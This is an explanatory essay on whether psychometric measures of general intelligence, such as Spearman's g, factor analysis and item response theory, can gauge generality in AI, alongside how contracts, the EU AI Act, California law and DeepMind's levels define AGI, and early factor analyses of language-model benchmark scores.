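# Can generality be measured in AI the way psychometrics measures it in people?

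## What do psychologists mean by general intelligence, and how do they measure it?

Psychologists infer that people have general intelligence because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Contracts, laws and company charters now refer to general artificial intelligence, but they define it by behaviour, for instance by whether a machine outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Whether the psychologists' method could be used in such definitions depends first on what it measures in people.

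The method is more than a century old and belongs to psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with mental measurement. Psychologists agree on most of the calculations but still disagree about what the result means.

### Correlation and the positive manifold

The English psychologist Charles Spearman laid the foundation for measuring general intelligence. *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (Spearman, 1904) compared schoolchildren's examination results with their performance on very simple sensory tasks, such as telling apart two tones of nearly the same pitch. His best-known figures come from a boys' preparatory school, and the main series includes only 22 pupils. He took their places in four school subjects, their rank in music and their pitch discrimination scores, and calculated the correlation between every pair.

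A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when scores on two tests rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 when there is no such tendency, and negative when high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. To compute it, we subtract each test's average from its scores and divide by the test's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. We then multiply each person's two results and average the products. Subtracting the average removes the overall level of the scores, so adding 40 marks to everybody's French paper would not change any correlation that involves French.

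These are Spearman's figures, before any correction:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Psychologists now use the term "positive manifold" for this pattern, in which scores on different ability tests all correlate positively across test-takers. It is a tendency, and many people are exceptions. Spearman mentions that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually.

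He also noticed that classics correlated most highly with everything else in the table, followed by French, then English and mathematics, and that this ranking hardly changed from column to column. He concluded that dissimilar abilities correlate only because they are all "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Later critics would argue for a group of functions rather than a single one.

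Spearman also worried about measurement error, because the chance error in every score weakens the correlations between tests. To correct for this, he divided each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. A test's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself. To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, while the man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives about 1, the right answer for two people aiming at the same bands. He then used the formula to claim, well beyond what his data supported, that whatever the school abilities have in common coincides completely with whatever the senses have in common. One of his two methods gave corrected values of 1.01 and 1.04, and since no real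 correlation exceeds 1, the correction was evidently adding error of its own. He conceded that his law needed a far larger body of evidence.

The positive manifold has held up well. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) put the average correlation across a wide range of human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. They also cite work that finds the pattern in many cultures and in several other species, including orangutans and dogs.

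### From a table of correlations to a general factor

Factor analysis is the statistical method that grew out of Spearman's reasoning. It explains the correlations among many tests by a few latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes and that the researcher infers from the pattern of observed scores. The simplest version has a single latent variable, the general factor or *g*. Each test has a loading, which expresses how strongly its scores depend on the factor. A person's restated score on test $i$ is then the loading $\lambda_i$ times the person's *g*, plus a remainder peculiar to that test and unrelated to anything else. Two tests can therefore correlate only through *g*, and their correlation must equal the product of their loadings:

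$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

The best-fitting loadings for Spearman's table are about 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music. Multiplying the loadings for classics and French gives a predicted correlation of 0.84, and Spearman observed 0.83. For pitch and music, the predicted correlation is 0.44 and the observed one is 0.40. The six loadings reproduce all fifteen correlations to within 0.06. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance (how much people's scores differ) that *g* accounts for, which is 92% for classics and 42% for music.

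One factor rarely explains all the correlations in a large battery, meaning a set of tests given together. The correlation between two vocabulary tests, for example, is usually higher than the product of their *g* loadings, because the tests share something beyond *g*. Spearman found this in 1904 when he compared two Latin papers with two French papers. The element common to the Latin papers overlapped with the element common to the French ones by only 74%, and the rest was specific to each language. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone argued for seven separate mental abilities with no *g* above them. But people who score high on one broad ability tend to score high on the others too, so applying factor analysis to the broad factors produces a general factor again. In most modern models, *g* is at the top of a hierarchy, above the broad abilities.

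Principal component analysis (PCA) is a related method that finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most total variance, then the weighted sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Unlike factor analysis, it involves no latent variable and makes no assumption about where scores come from. Researchers often treat the first component as a general factor, as Krakauer (2026) does in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and in practice the two methods tend to rank test-takers similarly. The percentages of variance they account for differ because factor analysis separates what the tests share from what is specific to each, while a principal component includes some of both. On Spearman's table, the single factor accounts for 63% of the variance and the first component for 68%.

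That gap depends on the number of tests, and the dependence is easy to work out. Suppose $K$ tests all correlate with one another at the same value $r$. Each restated test contributes a variance of 1, so the total is $K$. The first component weights all the tests equally, and its variance (the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, in the language of linear algebra) is $1 + (K-1)r$. Its share of the total is

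$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If every pair of tests correlates at $r = 0.45$, the first component of a five-test battery accounts for 2.8 out of 5 units of variance, or 56%. At the same correlation, the share is 72.5% for two tests, about 50% for twelve (5.95 out of 12), and 46% for fifty. A one-factor model fitted to the same data gives 45% at every length. First-component percentages from batteries of different lengths therefore cannot be compared directly, and 56% from five tests is no evidence of a stronger general factor than 50% from twelve. A reader who knows the number of tests, $K$, and the first component's share, $s$, can estimate the average correlation as roughly $(Ks-1)/(K-1)$ and compare that instead.

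Ilić and Gignac say that *g* usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in people's test scores, while Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, give 40 to 60%. These figures depend on which tests are used as well as how many. A battery with eight verbal tests and one spatial test will yield a general factor weighted toward verbal ability, and the loading of any one test shifts somewhat with the other tests in the battery.

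### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll map of abilities

The standard classification of human abilities is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's, split general ability into fluid intelligence, which is used to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is what a person has learned. His student John Horn added more broad abilities, and neither of them placed *g* above these abilities. John Carroll later surveyed the factor-analytic literature and arranged its results in three layers, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and *g* at the top.

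The current version has about 16 broad abilities. Ilić and Gignac single out seven that researchers study most:

| Broad ability | What it covers | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Solving novel problems | Completing patterns in a grid of figures |
| Comprehension-knowledge (Gc) | Knowledge that a culture values | Vocabulary |
| Short-term memory (Gsm) | Holding information for up to a minute | Repeating a string of digits |
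| Visual processing (Gv) | Thinking with shapes and space | Rotating an object in the mind |
| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Mathematical symbols and procedures | Arithmetic |
| Processing speed (Gs) | Doing easy things fast | Judging two briefly shown figures |
| Reading and writing (Grw) | Literacy | Reading comprehension |

Narrow abilities sit below these. Quantitative reasoning, for example, is one of the narrow abilities under fluid reasoning.

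Conway and colleagues object to calling CHC a theory. They consider it an excellent model of how human test scores covary, but one that doesn't explain what happens in the mind of someone solving a test question. The objection is fair, and it matters in practice because CHC's list of broad abilities comes from human scores. Using that list as a checklist for another kind of test-taker assumes that the test-taker's abilities divide up in the same way.

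### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Factor analysis usually starts from total scores on whole tests. Item response theory (IRT) goes down to the single question, and it places people's ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. In a common form, the probability that a person of ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ its discrimination, meaning how sharply success rises with ability. Take $a = 1$. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more ability raises it to 73%, two units to 88%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%.

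With this model, psychologists can compare people who answered different questions, which they can't do reliably by counting correct answers. Someone who gets six of ten hard questions right can score higher than someone who gets nine of ten easy ones, because the model accounts for difficulty. This works only if each question is equally hard for everyone of equal ability. That condition, called measurement invariance, can't be assumed to hold between people and machines.

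Ability in item response theory (IRT), written $\theta$, is a latent variable like *g*. In both cases, a model can fit the data very well even if no single thing in the head corresponds to the variable.

### Is *g* a summary or a cause?

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan et al., 2006) distinguishes psychometric *g* from psychological *g*. Psychometric *g* is an index, derived from factor analysis, of how strongly scores on different tests correlate, and hardly anybody disputes it. Psychological *g* would be a real property of people, such as the speed or efficiency of their brains, that makes them good or bad at all the tests at once, and its existence is very much disputed.

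*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference with two comparisons. If a set of mediocre thermometers were read at many times and places, a factor analysis of the readings would find one dominant factor, temperature, which is a real quantity that causes every reading. An economic index, by contrast, sums up many facts about an economy. It rises because firms are doing well, and nobody thinks it makes them do well. Psychometricians call the thermometer kind of latent variable reflective and the index kind formative. The correlations alone do not show which kind *g* is.

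A general factor across people does not imply that each brain contains one general module. This kind of factor analysis describes differences between people, which may have little to do with how any one person does a task. In an example from Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, we can know that hours of training explain much of the difference between chess players and still know almost nothing about how a player finds a move.

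Predictive power does not show that *g* is a cause either, because an index can also predict well. Conway and colleagues reject a causal *g* but accept that *g* predicts school achievement, job performance, income, health, and longevity.

### Four explanations of the positive manifold

**A common capacity.** Spearman came to think of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Later researchers have proposed processing speed, working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information over short periods), control of attention, brain size and neural efficiency. A single capacity would be a simple explanation for a consistent finding. Krakauer cites work in which independently assembled test batteries yielded general factors that correlated above 0.95 with one another, as one would expect if they all measured the same thing. There is good evidence that several of the proposed candidates play a part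 in intelligence, but van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues observe that researchers have not accepted any as the single cause. The agreement between batteries also doesn't settle the question, because two broad batteries that drew on the same large pool of separate processes would presumably agree closely too.

**Overlapping samples.** In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), the educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that Spearman's evidence could not establish a common capacity. He invented ten "tests", each scored by adding up a particular set of dice. Some dice counted towards only one test. Another 36 counted towards several, but none towards more than five, so there was no general factor. Two of the tests used 20 and 21 dice and had five in common, which gives a correlation of 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice to imitate a class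 of 36 boys, and the scores met Spearman's own criterion for a general factor. Thomson estimated that it would take more than a thousand test-takers even to begin to distinguish his arrangement from one with a real general factor.

Thomson wrote that general ability might well exist and that, mathematically, the question was "entirely open". He had chosen the arrangement of dice with some care, and Spearman complained about this at the time. Thomson replied that an arrangement need not be random to show that the criterion could not distinguish scores produced with a general factor from scores produced without one.

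In its mature form, the theory holds that the mind contains a very large number of elementary units, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a sample of them. If one test uses a random fraction $p_1$ of the bonds and another uses a random fraction $p_2$, their expected correlation is $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$. For example, two tests that each use half of the bonds have an expected correlation of 0.5.

That formula has exactly the form of a one-factor model with loadings $\sqrt{p_1}$ and $\sqrt{p_2}$, and Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, bases a defence of Spearman on it. Tredoux argues that if every bond can contribute to every test, then every bond is already a piece of general ability, and Thomson has only divided *g* into parts and renamed them. This argument has force against Thomson's later theory, but less against his dice of 1916, where nothing was shared by more than half of the tests.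 Even in the later theory, the two sides differ in substance, because two people with the same total may get it from quite different bonds and so need not share any single property.

The theory also faces empirical objections, and van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues list three from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, although a narrow test should sample few bonds. Some tests that look unrelated correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas the theory predicts a general decline. By 2017 van der Maas, Kan and colleagues were less sure that the findings behind these objections were robust.

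Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues offer their own explanation, called mutualism, which they borrow from ecology. Suppose a biologist finds that lakes with clear water also have more fish and more kinds of plant. These features can occur together because they support one another, without a single underlying cause. In the same way, they suggest, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, better strategies make memory more efficient, and language and reasoning improve each other.

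In their model each mental process $x_i$ grows towards a limit $K_i$, which differs from person to person, and gets a push from each of the other processes, with strength $M_{ij}$. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

so that a person's final level in one process depends partly on the levels of all the others. The authors simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. They drew the limits independently, so that a high limit for one process told nothing about the limits for the rest. With all the $M_{ij}$ at zero, the final scores were uncorrelated. With every $M_{ij}$ at 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and one factor fitted the data well. For comparison they ran a version with a built-in common cause and no mutual support, and its correlations looked almost the same.

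The resemblance can also be shown mathematically. When all the interactions are equal, the mutualism model and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply the same table of correlations, so they can't be told apart using test data from a single point in time, however much is collected. The models differ in how they explain an individual's scores. In the mutualism model, one person may score high because of an exceptionally high limit for memory, another because of an exceptionally high limit for language, and a third because no limit is especially low.

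Evidence from development could help decide between the competing explanations of *g*, but it is mixed. Test performance in the first three years of life hardly predicts scores at 18, a pattern the mutualism model reproduces. Gilles Gignac, who co-wrote the study with Ilić, has challenged the model by arguing that *g* is already stable from the age of three, when abilities have had little time to support one another. Van der Maas and Kan dispute his premise.

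**Process overlap.** Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory in 2016, a sampling theory that specifies the kinds of mental process involved. Some processes serve many kinds of task, above all the executive processes that direct attention, keep a goal in mind and suppress distractions. Others serve only verbal tasks, or only spatial ones. Each test question draws on several processes of both kinds, and no single process is used in every question. Tests correlate because they share executive processes. Tests with similar content form clusters because they also share specialised processes (Burgoyne et al., 2022). The theory therefore accounts for broad abilities as well as *g*, a hierarchy that Thomson's version had trouble explaining.

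The theory also has its own form of IRT, in which a strong process can make up for a weak one only within the same domain. A person must meet a question's spatial and executive demands separately, so the chances of meeting each are multiplied. Weak executive processes therefore limit performance across all kinds of questions. For example, someone three units above a question's spatial difficulty and one unit below its executive difficulty has a 95% chance of meeting the spatial demand and a 27% chance of meeting the executive one, which gives about a 26% chance of a correct answer. If strengths and weaknesses simply added up, the chance would be 88%.

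To test the idea, Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 uncorrelated processes, and generated their scores on nine tests. A standard hierarchical model with *g* at the top fitted these scores almost perfectly, even though the simulation included no general ability. Three simulated measures of separate executive processes each explained about 16% of *g*. But when the researchers reanalysed three earlier studies, with 243, 234 and 945 participants, only one kind of executive function explained anything in *g* that the others did not. They attributed the mismatch to the poor quality of existing attention tests. That may be right, since these tests are known to be unreliable, but for now the theory's most distinctive prediction lacks support. Defenders of *g* were unimpressed from the start, and the subtitle of *Getting Spearman off the skyhook* (2016) places the theory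 in a century of "attempts to vanquish *g*".

If process overlap is right, an IQ score is an index like those used in economics. Kovacs and Conway accept this in *What Is IQ?* (2019) and redefine IQ as such an index. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues point out that the four explanations can all be partly true at once, and propose a network model that combines several of them.

### Two meanings of "general"

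Whichever explanation is correct, psychologists' *g* is a property of a group of test-takers. It exists because people differ and because those who do better on one test tend to do better on others. Krakauer notes that in psychology "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, not simply their number. In everyday speech and most talk about AI, "general" instead refers to the breadth of what a single person or machine can do.

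Test scores can show a strong general factor even when everyone tested has little ability. Suppose three machines take a battery of tests, each marked out of 100, and one machine scores 5 on every test, another scores 10 and the third scores 15. Every pair of tests then correlates at exactly 1, and the first component accounts for 100% of the variance. This is a perfect general factor, far stronger than any ever found in people.

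Now imagine three other machines that take three tests. The first machine scores 98, 96 and 97, the second scores 96, 97 and 98, and the third scores 97, 98 and 96. Every pair of tests correlates at −0.5, so there is no positive manifold and therefore no general factor, even though all three machines are close to perfect on every test.

Some psychologists accept that generality can exist even at a very low level of performance. Ilić and Gignac note that the positive manifold appears in people at every level of ability. Gignac and Eva Szodorai had earlier proposed using "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term with several competing definitions, to mean a positive manifold among AI systems. AGI in this sense can exist at any level of performance, whereas computer scientists and the public mostly use the term for a particular level, usually the human one. Ilić and Gignac prefer the broader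 term "artificial general ability" in their study because it is disputed whether language models have genuine intelligence.

The ambiguity does little harm with people, because almost every adult can hold a conversation, find the way home, recognise faces and pick up a new card game. A person's *g* score ranks them against others who share this breadth of ability. A machine may not have that breadth, and ranking high on a general factor among other machines does not show that it does.

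## How do contracts and laws define general AI?

People who write contracts and laws about general AI care about breadth, but they have tried to measure it in different ways. OpenAI defines general AI by the work a system can do, and its agreement with Microsoft reportedly also uses profit as a criterion. European law relies on the range of tasks a model can perform, with computation as a proxy. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a grid of breadth and performance. None of these definitions specifies a particular test of ability.

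### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The software developer Simon Willison dates the charter to April 2018 and found, using archived web pages, that the definition has not changed since at least March 2019 (Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

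The definition doesn't specify whether "most" work is measured by occupations, hours or wages. Suppose an AI system outperforms people in six out of ten occupations, and those six account for 30% of all wages. It outperforms people at most work if measured by occupations, but not if measured by wages. "Humans" might also mean average workers or the specialists an employer would hire. A Reuters column, *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, adds that it may be impossible to measure any of this before a system is in use, and that legal or ethical objections may slow its use in jobs it could do well.

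OpenAI's wording doesn't exclude physical work either, although many people who paraphrase it do. For example, Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, describes a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. That standard is much easier to meet because it leaves out manual work and only requires a system to equal people, whereas the charter requires it to outperform them.

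OpenAI's charter does not specify who decides whether a system meets its definition of AGI, but one of OpenAI's commitments depends on that definition. If another safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Someone would therefore have to forecast when a system will meet the definition, without an agreed way to tell whether one already has.

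### The Microsoft agreement

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", but AGI itself was to stay outside the deal. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission. According to a news item, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

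This is the charter's definition, except that it refers to a single system instead of several, which could have mattered in a dispute. A company with a hundred specialised systems that together outperform people at most work could argue that it had met the charter's definition, but no single one of those systems would meet the contract's.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that decision would have ended Microsoft's rights to the technology. Nolan writes that Microsoft reportedly feared OpenAI would declare AGI early, based on a single high-performing model.

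Citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors, the news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had set a profit threshold for AGI in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. According to the passage that Willison reproduces, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's summary of the report, *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, presents this threshold as an addition to the definition based on work, so a system would have had to satisfy both.

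Profit alone is weak evidence of breadth, since a system that only discovered drugs might conceivably earn $100 billion. The figure came from a limit on investors' returns, not from any set of tasks. It was also less concrete than it looks, because the condition was an ability to generate the profits, which somebody would have had to judge before the money came in. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

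In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced a new judge for the next version of the agreement, an independent expert panel that would verify any declaration of AGI. Until the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft, about 20% of the total according to Reuters. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would also last until AGI, but it could keep using the models and products until 2032 regardless.

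The companies did not publish the panel's members or criteria, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin of billion-dollar deals* points out. The article also notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months earlier. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed the idea of a company awarding itself an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

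In a February 2026 joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. The companies did not publish the definition, so the public could not tell whether the $100 billion was still part of it.

The clause was gone two months later, under an amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Accountants can check both the date and the sum. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products until 2032 but loses exclusivity. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, and Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, reports that the expert panel was dropped too.

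### The "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

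Brockman was no more exact in a longer conversation recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI a "blurry thing" that people define in their own ways. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it hadn't happened like that. He thought that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold.

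Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, a research association, complained that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. That criticism seems right, though it is also easier to use the term loosely once no payment depends on it.

The term still has some legal force, however. OpenAI's articles of incorporation, as The Verge quotes them in *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), give its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, they obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only this mission in decisions about safety and security, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Such a duty can bind directors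 before AGI exists, so nobody has to determine when it arrives. But the duty is harder to enforce if the people who owe it can't say what AGI is. Altman's *Our principles* (2026), published the day before the Microsoft clause ended, repeats the mission but doesn't define AGI.

Reuters cites a report by The Information that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could also depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. The public does not know which definition of AGI such a condition would use.

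### European law: generality and computation

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models" and does not use the term AGI. Article 3 defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. It depends on the range of tasks a model can perform and includes no comparison with people beyond whatever "competently" implies, so a model can qualify without outperforming anyone.

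The preamble suggests that models should count as having significant generality if they have at least a billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns) and were trained on large amounts of data in a largely self-supervised way. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission turned this into a threshold for computation. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it, and if it can generate language, or images or video from text.

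The two figures fit together. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A billion-parameter model therefore reaches the threshold after

$$\frac{10^{23}}{6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13}$$

tokens, or 17 trillion, which is a very large amount of text for so small a model. In a draft a few months earlier, the Commission had put the threshold ten times lower.

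The Commission treats the figure as indicative, and whether a model is general-purpose still depends on the wording of the Act. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer uses $10^{24}$ operations to train a model that only transcribes speech. The model is well over the threshold and produces text, but it isn't general-purpose because its range of tasks is narrow. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually general. Developers first assess their own models, the Commission supervises them, and the EU's courts have the final say on what the Act's wording means.

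Above a second threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. The developer must notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act. These criteria are the closest European law comes to measuring generality. They include benchmarks, the number of tasks a model can do without further training, and its ability to learn new ones. But legislators did not name any benchmark, say how to count tasks, or set a passing score.

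### American law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, takes a similar approach. It defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The word "designed" is a small difference from the European text, because it refers to what the developer intended to build rather than the generality the model displays. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Both laws describe breadth in similar words and base their numerical thresholds on computation, which developers can calculate from their own records. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

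Federal law has long defined artificial intelligence without requiring breadth. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which includes a program that only recommends films. AGI appears in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Defense Department to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes analysing technologies that could enable AGI. No payment or penalty depends on whether the committee finds that AGI has arrived.

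### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Contracts and statutes need a threshold that separates AGI from other systems. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed levels instead. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and liked that OpenAI's focuses on what systems can do, but objected that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear market price. They also wanted to count what a system is able to do even if nobody has deployed it.

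Their proposal is a grid with two dimensions. One is performance, which they measure against people, and the other is generality, which has only two values, narrow and general. A general system covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. These are the levels, with the authors' own examples from 2023:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
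| 0: No AI | None by AI | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
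| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None yet |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, so the median is much higher than it would be for the world's whole population. A system reaches a level of AGI when it performs at that level on most of the tasks, and it may do much better on some. The authors thought that "Competent AGI" came closest to what many people had meant by AGI.

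The grid separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do, while a phrase like "human-level AI" blurs the two. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperforms every human at one task, while the ChatGPT of 2023 did many tasks rather poorly. Because the levels are based on how people perform, a system's place in the grid doesn't depend on other AI systems, whereas a general factor can only be estimated from a group of test-takers.

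The paper's idea has lasted better than its examples. A leading machine-learning conference published the paper in 2024, and in 2025 DeepMind used its grid in safety work that focused on systems at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The AGI Society considered the grid, among other frameworks, when it examined the claims about Astra, but concluded that there is still no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. A more recent definition scores systems against a profile of human abilities.

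Morris and colleagues did not supply a test either, or give anyone the authority to award a level. They suggested a "living benchmark" to which researchers would keep adding tasks, but left open which tasks belong in it, what proportion a system must master, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

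## Do the test scores of AI systems show a general factor?

Researchers can apply the psychologists' method to AI by using models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then correlate the columns. A correlation of 0.7 between a coding benchmark and a law benchmark means that models that write better code also tend to answer more legal questions correctly. The factor analysis then works as it does for Spearman's schoolboys.

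Researchers have mostly looked for a general factor in large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, because many of these models have public scores on the same tests.

### A definition of AGI based on correlations

Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, proposed that AGI should mean for machines what general intelligence means for people. They define it as a theoretical construct that represents the variance AI systems' scores have in common. To look for it, researchers would give many different AI systems a wide range of tests in more than one modality, such as verbal and spatial tests. Positive correlations among the scores would suggest a general factor, and a factor analysis in which every test loads positively on a single factor would add support.

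Gignac and Szodorai reject the common definition of AGI as human-level performance, because *g* appears in people at every level of ability. They also reject definitions of AGI as the ability to learn and act in many environments, which are also common and among which they include DeepMind's levels. They object that these definitions describe intelligence but leave out what makes it general.

AGI in this sense is a property of a population of systems, as *g* is of a population of people, so no single system could reach it and no company could announce it. It is therefore useless as a contract milestone, but researchers can check claims about it against public scores.

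Gignac and Szodorai also argue that a test of intelligence must be new to whoever takes it. In one study they cite, people who took a 36-question test of abstract reasoning three times solved about two more questions on each new attempt, but later research found that repeating the test does not improve people's reasoning ability. AI developers often train systems on material that resembles the tests or contains them, so Gignac and Szodorai think a general factor in AI scores might be better described as "artificial general achievement".

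### Two early studies

According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), the first factor analysis of language models was *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023). It analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of language tests. The models were released between 2020 and early 2023 and included several versions of GPT-3. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, a little above the usual figure for people. Not all the correlations were positive. The correlation between TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and BLiMP, a test of grammar, was −0.05.

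Burnell and colleagues settled on three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together, the three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. A second analysis with a Bayesian method, which works better with small samples, produced nearly the same factors. The researchers concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic".

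Gignac and Szodorai thought the same result pointed towards a general factor, because the three factors correlated with one another, as broad abilities do in people. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22. By Spearman's rule that a correlation equals the product of two loadings, the loadings on the general factor would be about 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling, so general ability would be almost the same thing as comprehension. These correlations, which come from only 29 models, are not enough to support either conclusion, because three loadings can reproduce three correlations exactly whether or not a general factor exists, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.22 runs from −0.14 to 0.53.

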